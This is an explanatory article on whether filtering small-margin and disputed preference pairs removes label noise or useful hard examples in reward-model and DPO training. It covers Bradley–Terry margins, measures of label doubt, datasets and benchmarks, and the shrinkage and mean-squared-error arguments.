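# Filtering low-margin and disputed preference pairs: does it remove label noise or useful hard examples?

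## Preference pairs, margins and what a filter does

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches it to predict the next word, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate good responses to instructions. In a later stage, preference tuning, developers collect two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another language model marks the better one. Developers use these comparisons partly because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

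A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Public collections range from a few thousand pairs to several hundred thousand, and many teams discard part of a collection before training on it. They usually remove pairs whose two responses score almost the same and pairs on which raters or scoring models disagree. A pair's margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes removing small-margin pairs as a common heuristic, based on the view that such pairs are noise.

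A preference pair records which response won but not by how much, often because developers dropped the margin that raters supplied. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so a pair rated 5 and 2 is recorded the same way as a pair rated 4 and 3. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted the rating gap inside the training loss, which forced the model to separate the responses in clear pairs by more than those in close pairs. The team removed this term for Llama 3, after its benefit had diminished with scale. A margin filter uses the rating gap more crudely, only to decide which pairs to keep.

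### From rewards to predicted preferences

Most methods for learning from comparisons rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a number, its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater picking response A over response B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 1.8, the margin is 0.2 and σ(0.2) is 0.55, so the model predicts that 55% of raters would pick A. Rewards of 3 and 0 give a margin of 3 and a prediction of 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 12.0 and 11.8 also give 55%, and the margin doesn't show whether both responses are excellent or both are poor. The formula also assumes that each response has one reward, the same for every rater, and that raters disagree only by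 chance.

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Nobody observes rewards directly, so training has to infer them from the recorded choices. It does so by minimising, averaged over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The loss is small when the model already scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and it grows when the model has them the wrong way round.

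| Margin under the current model | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight of the pair in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, σ(−margin), which determines how strongly a pair moves the model. A pair with a margin of 3 has almost no further effect. A pair that the model ranks against its label has the largest effect, which is desirable if the label is right but harmful if it is wrong.

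### DPO and the implicit reward

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which only scores responses. They then train the language model to write responses that earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

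The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the known solution of the penalised problem. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language model gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) for the reference model's. The best language model makes π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

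r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

and the DPO loss is the reward model loss with r̂ in place of r:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r)).

Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. With β at 0.01, the value Pang and colleagues use, the implicit reward margin is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which gives a predicted probability of 55% that the chosen response is preferred. If the log-probabilities instead fell by 5 for the chosen response and 25 for the rejected one, the margin and the loss would be the same, even though the chosen response would have become less likely.

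The weights in the table also apply to DPO, with the implicit margin in the first column. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

### The filter, step by step

A margin filter runs before the main training and needs nothing more than a score for each response.

1. Score both responses in every pair.
2. Subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.
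3. Sort the pairs by this margin.
4. Choose a cut-off, either as a value (every gap above 1) or as a share (the top tenth).
5. Train on the pairs above the cut-off, with the usual loss.

The scores can come from ratings already in the dataset or a separate reward model, which give an external margin, or from a model that has already had some DPO training, which gives an implicit margin. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use both kinds in *Less is More*. They run DPO on a small model with a random sample of the data, compute an implicit margin for every pair from how that model changed, and compute an external margin with a reward model. They then clip and rescale each margin to a value between 0 and 1, treat it as the probability that the label is right, and combine the values as if the sources were independent. A pair at 0.9 on one source and 0.1 on the other therefore gets 0.5, the same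 as a pair on which both sources are neutral. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, they keep only the top tenth.

Whether the margin keeps its sign affects what a filter removes. With a signed margin, a positive cut-off removes close pairs and every pair that the scorer ranks against the label, however wide the gap. A filter on the absolute gap keeps pairs that the scorer ranks against the label if the gap is wide enough. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) filter on the absolute gap between two risk scores when they build training pairs for safety, because marginal pairs give "weak or misleading learning signals". Since a margin does not measure absolute quality, they also require the chosen response to fall below a risk limit, which excludes pairs that merely rank one harmful answer above another.

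The source of the score also affects what a filter can remove. In UltraFeedback, the higher-rated response becomes the chosen one, so the rating gap is never negative. A filter on that gap can remove close calls, but not pairs that the rater got wrong by a wide margin. Cut-offs also do not carry over between scorers. A Bradley–Terry margin of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% preference, but there is no reason to expect the same of a 1.0 gap between two ratings.

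### Datasets and tests

Several datasets recur in the experiments on filtering. To build UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The full set has 340,025 comparison pairs, while the version Pang and colleagues used in their DPO experiments has about 61,000, roughly one per prompt. Argilla 7k is a mixture of about 7,000 pairs from several sources, with ratings by language models. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human choices between an assistant's replies in conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts.

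The fifth, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), draws its preferences from online communities on 18 topics and comes with its own guidelines for filtering pairs by margin. Cui and colleagues followed those guidelines when they added SHP to their reward model's training data, keeping only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other, with at most five pairs per post. That left 198,556 pairs.

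Researchers mostly evaluate trained language models by using another model as a judge. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average is the win rate. Such judges favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate of one version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 64.3% when the prompt asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones. They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which rose only from 41.9% to 51.6% with the same change of prompt.

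Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected its 500 prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. The choice of judge affects the scores on both tests. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge throughout to save money, so their win rates are a fair guide to how methods rank within their study but a poor basis for comparison with other papers.

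*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts from chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A model passes an item when it scores the chosen response higher. Models trained with DPO can also be tested, through their implicit rewards. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor built from new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

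### How much a cut-off removes

Small margins are common. Pang and colleagues plot the rating gaps in UltraFeedback and Argilla 7k and put about half the pairs in each below 1.0. However, they count only 18,653 UltraFeedback pairs at a cut-off of 1, which is about 30% of 61,000 (they give it as 25%). Their count reaches half, or 30,653 pairs, at a cut-off of 1.5. The mismatch may come from ratings that move in coarse steps. Many pairs would then have a gap exactly equal to a cut-off, so counts of gaps "below 1" and "up to 1" could differ by thousands. On either count, a filter at 1.0 removes a large part of the dataset, and even their cut-off of 0.5 singles out 7,387 pairs.

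Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model's ranking matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. A filter that removes pairs with a signed margin below zero would therefore drop 20–30% of those datasets, but none of the close pairs that the model ranks as labelled. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the labels are arbitrary or rest on nearly identical responses, though the reward model can also be wrong.

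Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single rater comparing two responses with a reward margin of 0.2 will pick the lower-reward one 45 times in 100, so one label is little better than a coin toss. But 0.2 is also the margin between two competent answers of which one is slightly better, and a model that already avoids bad answers may have mostly such comparisons left to learn from. A small margin is therefore a sign of both an unreliable label and a fine distinction, and the margin alone is not enough to tell whether a filter that discards tens of thousands of such pairs is mostly removing label noise or useful examples.

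## What makes a pair doubtful, and how doubt is measured

Whether a filter removes noise or useful examples depends on why the discarded pairs scored low. A pair can score low for at least five reasons, which call for different treatment. For example, a wrong label needs correcting, while a correct label on a difficult question may be worth keeping.

### Five kinds of doubtful pair

Each invented pair below is a clean case of one kind. Real pairs often mix them.

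- A near tie. The prompt asks for a synonym of "happy". The chosen response is "cheerful" and the rejected one is "joyful". Careful raters would split close to evenly, and few of them would care which response won.
- A mislabelled pair. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The chosen response is "Sydney" and the rejected one is "Canberra". The rater slipped or did not know, and swapping the label would turn this into a good training example.
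- A divided public. The prompt asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. The chosen response is one line long, and the rejected one is a full page covering different fabrics. Half the public wants the short answer and half wants the long one, and each person is sure. The votes look like those for a near tie, but the responses differ a great deal.
- Reward models that disagree. A programmer asks how to kill a Python process. The chosen response gives the command, and the rejected one advises against violence. Nearly everyone would pick the command. A reward model trained on coding data also scores it higher, but one trained mostly on safety data might react to the word "kill" and score the warning higher.
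- A pair too hard for one model. The prompt asks for 4,817 × 392. The chosen response is 1,888,264 and the rejected one is 1,888,364. A calculator confirms the label, but a small model may have no way to tell the two numbers apart. A larger model may manage easily, so the same pair can be hard for one model and not for another.

"Disputed pair" is a looser term for any pair on which raters or reward models differ. All five kinds can produce such a dispute.

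### Why one score fits all five

Suppose a reward model gives each of these pairs a margin of −0.2, slightly against the label. For the synonyms, this reflects a trivial difference between two good answers. For the Australian pair, it could mean that the model slightly favors the right answer but has limited knowledge of geography. For the multiplication, it is close to a random guess. For the Python pair, the margin depends on which reward model is used, and another might give +3.

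The wine stain pair gets a small margin for a different reason. If the training data contain votes from both camps, the model has to fit a split of about 50–50, which the Bradley–Terry formula can do only with a margin near zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin.

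A margin of −4 is no easier to interpret. The obvious explanation is a wrong label, but a reward model that scores bullet points much higher could also produce −4 on a near tie if only the rejected response has them. On the wine stain pair, the label may come from someone who likes short answers, while the reward model was trained mostly on labels from people who like long ones. On the multiplication pair, the reward model may score the wrong answer higher because its working is neater.

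Near ties and hard pairs are especially easy to confuse. *VA-Judger* (2026), which describes a reward model for video with sound, sets apart pairs of clips with similar overall quality. In a pilot on 200 such pairs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human judgments on 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. If the clips are near ties, no judge could do much better, since a second group of people would not match the first either. If people agree with one another, the pairs are too hard for Gemini. A second round of human labels would help show which explanation is right. The researchers treated the differences as subtle but real, and used human labels instead of Gemini's verdicts for all 9,146 such pairs.

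### Seven measures of doubt

| Measure | Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | Rating of the chosen response minus rating of the rejected one | Ratings in the dataset |
| External margin from a reward model | r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) | A separate reward model |
| Implicit margin | r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r), with r̂ the implicit reward | A model before and after DPO |
| Validation loss | −log σ(implicit margin), from a model not trained on the pair | DPO runs on parts of the data |
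| Learned step | The training step after which the model ranks a held-out pair correctly for good | A check of the pair after every update |
| Vote share | Votes for one response divided by all votes | Several raters per pair |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the margin across reward models | Several reward models |

The rating gap takes no extra work to obtain where ratings already exist, which is partly why Pang and colleagues use it. It can flag near ties if the rater is competent, but it can't flag mislabelled pairs in a dataset like UltraFeedback, where the ratings determine the labels. One rater's scores also don't show whether the public is divided over a pair, whether other scorers would agree, or whether the pair would be hard for a particular model.

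A margin from a separate reward model can be negative, so it can flag a mislabelled pair if the reward model is right. It can also flag near ties. It is much less useful for finding pairs that split raters' votes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models give these pairs margins similar to those of pairs on which raters agree. A margin from a single reward model also doesn't show whether another model would disagree, and a pair that is too hard for the model can look like either a near tie or a wrong label.

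How often negative margins occur depends on the task as well as the labels. Djuhera and colleagues scored five datasets, and their reward model contradicted fewer labels in the one that consists only of code than in the other four. They suggest that a missing feature or a syntax error makes the better response easier for both people and reward models to identify.

#### Measures from DPO training

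The implicit margin, the validation loss and the learned step all come from the same quantity. To compute validation loss, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the dataset in half, run DPO on one half and measure the loss on the other. They do this in both directions for three random splits, training six models in total, and average the three losses this gives for each pair. The learned step is the earliest step after which a held-out pair's implicit margin stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a predicted 60% chance of the recorded choice. Tracking every pair through training takes a lot of compute, so they use validation loss as a substitute that takes less.

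With a single model, sorting held-out pairs from highest to lowest validation loss is the same as sorting them from lowest to highest signed implicit margin, because the loss, −log σ of the margin, always falls as the margin rises. A loss of 0.69 means a margin of zero, and any higher loss means that the model ranks the pair against its label. Averaging over several models can change the order a little.

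The model must not have trained on the pair, because a wrong label is easy to learn. When Deng and colleagues ran DPO separately on pairs with strongly positive and strongly negative margins, the training loss fell about equally fast on both. A model trained on the Australian pair can soon reach a low loss on "Sydney", so the training loss would not reveal the mistake.

All three measures can flag both mislabelled pairs and pairs too hard for the model, but none distinguishes between the two. Gao and colleagues looked at examples from Argilla 7k at several levels of validation loss. Around the 60th percentile, the labels were right but the tasks were demanding, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. They judged two of the three pairs with the highest losses to be mislabelled. In one of these two, the chosen response to a multiple-choice question was long and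 gushing, while the rejected one was a plain "Yes".

Near ties should have a loss close to 0.69, and so should pairs that divide the public, if both tastes are common in the training data. These measures will not detect mistakes that raters make consistently, because the model learns the mistake from one half of the data and then gives it a low loss in the other half. A reward model trained on the same labels has the same weakness.

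#### Vote share

If three of five raters pick response A, A's vote share is 0.6. Fang and colleagues train on this share as a "soft label" instead of reducing it to the majority's choice. Of the seven measures, only vote share can directly show that people disagree. It can also expose a careless label, since one rater who chose "Sydney" would be outnumbered by four who chose "Canberra". It would not reveal an error that most people share, and it contains no information about reward models or what a model would find hard.

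Few datasets have enough raters per pair to measure precisely what share of people prefer a given response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has four human raters per pair, and after aggregation the share can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With so few votes, a pair can look unanimous by chance. If the population is evenly split, four randomly chosen raters will all agree one time in eight.

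Even a precise vote share does not separate a near tie from a divided public. Fang and colleagues study a model in which people's valuations of a response follow a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. The share of people who prefer A to B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where r is the mean, s the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in means of 0.1 with a combined standard deviation of 0.4 gives 60%. A difference of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4 also gives 60%. The first is close to a near tie, and the second is a public with strong and conflicting tastes. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the vote shares unchanged, so votes alone cannot fix the size of either.

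Fang and colleagues add two labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar, and show that these are enough to recover both the mean and the standard deviation. They take the labels from reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the result depends on how good those models are. Zhang and colleagues instead use the strength of each vote. They set aside pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference, and treat pairs with significant preferences in both directions as a separate group. This seems to be the most direct way to tell near ties from pairs on which raters disagree, but it requires raters to report how strong their preferences are.

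A reward model can also output a distribution of scores instead of a single Bradley–Terry score, which cannot distinguish an ambiguous comparison from disagreement among raters. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a wide distribution indicates ambiguity, while one with several peaks can represent disagreement.

#### Spread across reward models

For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. They computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins for every pair in HH-RLHF. The standard deviation was low and stable for pairs with middling margins, including near ties, and rose for pairs with very negative or very positive ones.

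Their examples show why. One prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses are short questions asking for more detail. The mean margin was 0.0027 and the standard deviation only 0.22, since all ten models gave the two responses nearly the same score. Another prompt asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies it. The mean margin was 9.16 and the standard deviation 0.99, so the size of the margin varied more between models, but almost certainly all ten scored the refusal higher. A filter that removes pairs with a large spread would therefore remove the address pair before the running pair. Counting how many models score each response higher would work better for near ties, because the running pair's mean and standard deviation imply a roughly even split.

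Ten models trained on the same labels are also likely to share most of their errors. Their spread mainly reflects randomness in training, so it is a weak test for the Python pair, where the dispute comes from different training data. For a dataset without human votes, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several reward models with different preference objectives and counts each model's higher-scored response as one synthetic vote. These votes can show that reward models disagree, but finding out whether people disagree requires asking them.

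### A near-zero margin and a strongly negative one

People sometimes use "low-margin" for two different kinds of pair. A near-zero margin means that the scorer gives the two responses nearly equal scores. If the margin is strongly negative, the scorer contradicts the label by scoring the rejected response much higher than the chosen one.

Wang and colleagues sorted a validation set by mean margin, divided it into groups of 500 pairs and had GPT-4 relabel every pair. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and only 16.4% of those with the lowest margins. If GPT-4 were always right, swapping all the labels in the lowest group would raise the share of correct labels from about 16% to about 84%. Swapping those in the near-zero group would not help, since about half would be wrong either way. GPT-4 makes mistakes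 and may share some biases with the reward models, so the true differences between the groups are probably smaller, but still large.

Negative margins are also common. In the HH-RLHF training set, about a quarter of the pairs had a mean margin below zero, even though all ten reward models had been trained on those labels.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They argue that a pair's weight in the DPO update is greatest when the margin is zero. This is true only if no margin is negative, because the weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero. They derive this too, but set negative margins aside as undesirable cases in which the model reverses the recorded preference. Their procedure, however, sorts pairs by signed margin and keeps the lowest tenth, so it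 selects the most negative pairs first. If more than a tenth of a dataset has negative margins, the scorer ranks every selected pair against its label. Their good results are therefore not straightforward evidence about near ties.

### Six pairs sorted three ways

The table below contains the five invented pairs and one clear pair, in which a sound recipe is chosen over a string of random words. The margins come from an imagined reward model and the validation losses from an imagined DPO run. Each filter removes two of the six pairs.

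| Pair | External margin | Validation loss | Drop lowest signed margins | Drop smallest absolute margins | Drop highest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair (recipe) | 4.0 | 0.13 | keep | keep | keep |
| Near tie (synonyms) | 0.1 | 0.74 | keep | drop | keep |
| Mislabelled (Australia) | −3.5 | 1.70 | drop | keep | drop |
| Divided public (wine stain) | 1.8 | 0.51 | keep | keep | keep |
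| Reward models disagree (Python) | −2.0 | 0.31 | drop | keep | keep |
| Too hard for the model (multiplication) | −0.2 | 1.17 | keep | drop | drop |

Each filter removes a different set of pairs. Sorting by signed margin removes the mislabeled pair, but also the Python pair, which is correctly labeled but misjudged by this reward model. Sorting by absolute margin keeps the mislabeled pair, the only one here that teaches something false, and removes the correctly labeled multiplication pair. Sorting by loss removes both the mislabeled pair and the multiplication pair. All three filters keep the wine stain pair, because both scorers lean towards the short answer and neither has any information about the people who want the long one.

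A filter that requires a signed margin of at least 0.5 would remove four of the six pairs and keep only the recipe and the wine stain. The loss column differs from the signed margin column only because the losses come from a different model. If one model had produced both, the two filters would have removed the same pairs.

### How well the measures agree

The choice of margin source matters because different sources can disagree about the same pair. Deng and colleagues compared two sources on UltraFeedback and found that their margins correlated only weakly. The external margin came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model with a high score on RewardBench. The implicit margin came from comparing a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters before and after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Pairs with strongly positive implicit margins had external margins across a broad range, including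 strongly negative ones, and vice versa. Deng and colleagues report the same pattern on other datasets.

Implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, correlated strongly, so a developer can use a small model to score a dataset with less compute. The correlation is weaker evidence that the margins are right, because both models belong to the Llama 3.2 family and learned from the same dataset, and are therefore likely to make similar mistakes.

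Strong reward models can also differ on how clear a pair is. Deng and colleagues examined pairs built from a model's own responses, where one reward model had picked the two responses with the widest margin. A second reward model with a similar RewardBench score gave some of these pairs ambiguous margins.

The results of Gao and colleagues are consistent with this. They sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, then compared the groups' margins from the ArmoRM reward model and their GPT-4 rating gaps. Difficult pairs tended to have more negative margins, but the three groups overlapped so much that neither measure reliably predicted validation loss. Validation loss and learned step, however, correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 in each of four models. Some of that correlation is expected, since both measures are derived from implicit margins on held-out pairs.

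Some evidence suggests that difficulty carries over between models. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the models learned the pairs in a fairly consistent order. Qi and colleagues also conclude that difficulty rankings are consistent across models. They selected data with three different pairs of models and found that reward models trained on the three selections scored about the same. This evidence is less direct, because different selections could also lead to similar scores.

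Two measures can also agree on the order of pairs but disagree on the size of the margins. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares UltraFeedback's rating gaps with the implicit margins of several DPO variants. Two of the variants had similar Spearman correlations, which depend only on order, but one had a much lower Pearson correlation, which also depends on whether the sizes rise in proportion. A filter that keeps the top tenth of pairs needs only the right order, but a filter with a fixed cut-off also needs the right sizes.

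## The argument for removing small-margin pairs

The case for a margin filter starts from the fact that labels on close pairs are unreliable. Djuhera and colleagues argue that near-tied pairs lower the signal-to-noise ratio in training and that their updates pull the model in incompatible directions. The argument has four steps.

1. Labels are wrong more often when the margin is small.
2. Wrong labels distort the reward that the model learns.
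3. A small-margin pair has little to teach anyway.
4. Removing such pairs therefore gains more than it costs.

There is good evidence that close pairs have more label errors, but the claim that those errors distort the reward is much weaker because it depends on the kind of error.

### Error rates at small margins

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) formalizes the higher error rate by assuming that a rater's chance of ordering two responses correctly starts at 50% when their true rewards are equal and rises with the gap between them. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this assumption. If the rewards of a language model's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raters who behave as Bradley–Terry predicts will label about 67.5% of random pairs correctly, even without carelessness.

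In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on the dataset, used it to score 512 of the training pairs, and sorted these into fifths by absolute margin. GPT-4 then compared the two responses in each pair 12 times.

| | Smallest margins (lowest fifth) | Largest margins (top fifth) |
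|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times | under 40% of pairs | over 50% of pairs |
| GPT-4 agreed with the original label | under 50% | 83% |

In the lowest fifth, nearly 40% of the pairs also had split verdicts, from 6–6 to 9–3. Each fifth has about 100 pairs, so the sampling error on these shares is around five percentage points. Agreement slightly below 50% is therefore consistent with chance.

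The result is harder to interpret because the reward model that scored the pairs had trained on the same labels that GPT-4 was checking. If a pair has a clearly better response but the wrong label, other pairs train the reward model to score that response higher, while the pair's own label trains it to do the opposite, and the margin can end up near zero. The lowest fifth may therefore contain mislabelled pairs as well as near ties. That would fit with GPT-4 giving unanimous verdicts on a good share of them, although 12 verdicts from one model show only that the model is consistent. A judge biased towards long answers, for example, could give the same verdict every time on a near tie.

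Other evidence doesn't have this problem. The near-chance agreement that Wang and colleagues found at near-zero margins came from pairs their reward models had not trained on. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, compares an automated judge's scores with 2,990 decisive human choices. The judge and the humans agreed about half the time when the judge's scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated their judgments after three days and were less consistent with their earlier choices on close calls.

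So a label on a small-margin pair is less likely to name the better response. At an exact tie, though, neither label is wrong.

### What random errors do to the learned reward

Deng and colleagues argue mathematically that errors distort the reward, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, so every pair has a true margin Δ. The rater sees this margin with an error ζ, which comes from outside the model, and so picks the better response with probability σ(Δ + ζ).

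When the margin is positive, the logistic curve gets flatter as it rises, so an error of −1 lowers the probability of a correct choice by more than an error of +1 raises it. On average, errors therefore pull the share of correct choices towards 50%, and the weights that best fit these choices are smaller than the true weights. If the errors are so large that every label is equally likely to be right or wrong, the best-fitting weights are zero.

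For example, suppose ζ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and a pair has a true margin of 1. Half the time, the rater judges as if the margin were 2 and picks the better response with a probability of 88%. The other half of the time, the margin looks like 0 and the probability is 50%. On average, the rater picks the better response 69% of the time. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives that the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log[q / (1 − q)], where q is the share of choices that go to a response. With q at 69%, a true margin of 1 therefore appears as 0.80.

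The table adds two other kinds of random error. The first flips a random 10% of labels. The second, from *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), divides the reward gap by a noise scale so that the amount of noise can vary between prompts. The last column doubles that scale.

| True margin | Learned margin with an error of ±1 | Learned margin with 10% of labels flipped | Learned margin with twice the noise |
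|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 | 1.50 |

None of these errors biases an exact tie. The Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split of choices at a tie, and flipping some of them at random doesn't change the expected split. The largest absolute loss is at a margin of 3, where the model predicts that about 5% of choices will go against the better response. Random flips raise that share to about 14%, which lowers the fitted margin.

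The proof by Deng and colleagues requires the error to be small compared with the margin, so that the pair stays on the part of the curve that flattens. Near a tie, an error can push the pair across zero to the part that steepens, and at a margin of exactly zero the effects of +1 and −1 cancel. The proof therefore applies least well to the pairs that a margin filter removes.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts split labels on close pairs, so it handles them correctly. Take 100 similar pairs with a true margin of 0.2, in which 55 labels favor the better response and 45 favor the worse one. When the model's margin is also 0.2, each of the 55 pushes it up with a weight of 0.45, and each of the 45 pushes it down with a weight of 0.55. The pushes total 24.75 in each direction, so the conflicting updates that Djuhera and colleagues describe keep the margin at its true value here. Deleting the 45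 "wrong" labels would leave 55 unanimous ones, and the model would keep raising the margin.

Shrinkage is also not always harmful. If every margin shrinks by the same factor, as when the noise doubles on every prompt, the reward model still ranks responses in the same order. In RLHF, halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which developers already tune.

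Forced choices are a possible exception. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if raters see some pairs as ties but have to pick a response, the learned reward will differ significantly from the true strength of their preferences. How much this matters for near ties depends on how raters pick. Suppose they see a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below 1, and toss a coin when they have to choose. The vote shares then exactly match those of the ±1 error in the table, so large margins shrink a little and ties stay at zero. If raters pick the longer response instead, ties shift away from zero.

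### Filtering as a correction

Deng and colleagues argue that a margin filter offsets parameter shrinkage by inflating the parameters. When the observed margin Δ + ζ is large, an error is unlikely to have reversed the preference. Filtering on the observed margin also keeps a larger share of the pairs with positive errors, so the remaining labels are more decisive than the true margins justify. If those labels never conflict, larger weights always reduce the loss, and Deng and colleagues note that training then needs regularization or early stopping.

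The two effects don't necessarily cancel. Suppose the error is again ±1 and the filter keeps pairs with an observed margin above 1.5. A pair with a true margin of 1 has an observed margin of 2 or 0. The filter keeps it only when the observed margin is 2, so the model learns a margin of 2. A pair with a true margin of 3 has an observed margin of 4 or 2, so the filter always keeps it and the model learns 2.61 as before. Without the filter, the learned margins were 0.80 and 2.61, close to the true ratio of one to three. With it, they are 2 and 2.61. In this example the filter makes the rewards less accurate, because the model now overstates moderate preferences and still understates strong ones.

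Deng and colleagues suggest that balancing shrinkage and inflation could improve results, then test this in experiments. The argument explains how a filter could help, but it doesn't show that small-margin pairs cause the shrinkage.

### The mean squared error argument

Lin and colleagues give a different derivation. They start from the fact that most datasets have one label per pair. If a share p of raters would pick the first response, the ideal loss would weight the two possible labels by p and 1 − p:

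expected loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

Training on a single label for the first response uses only −log σ(Δ). The two losses differ by (1 − p)Δ, and Lin and colleagues want to keep the average square of this difference small. They write it as

MSE = [Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E[Δ²],

where E is the average over the dataset and Var the variance. The first factor shrinks when p is high and varies little between pairs, so they conclude that developers should select pairs with large and consistent margins.

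The formula multiplies two averages as if they were independent, but both depend on the margin. Under Bradley–Terry, p is σ(Δ), so selecting large margins lowers the first factor and raises the second. For a single pair, the two factors together give

[Δσ(−Δ)]².

| Margin Δ | 0 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between the losses | 0 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

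The difference is zero at a tie and largest at a margin of about 1.28. A pair at 0.2 contributes less error than a pair at 3, and only margins above about 3.7 contribute even less. The average absolute margin in the training data of Lin and colleagues was between 1.1 and 1.3, depending on the model, so their typical pair was close to where the error is largest. By this measure, a filter that removes everything below 1 would discard many pairs with a small error and keep those with the largest.

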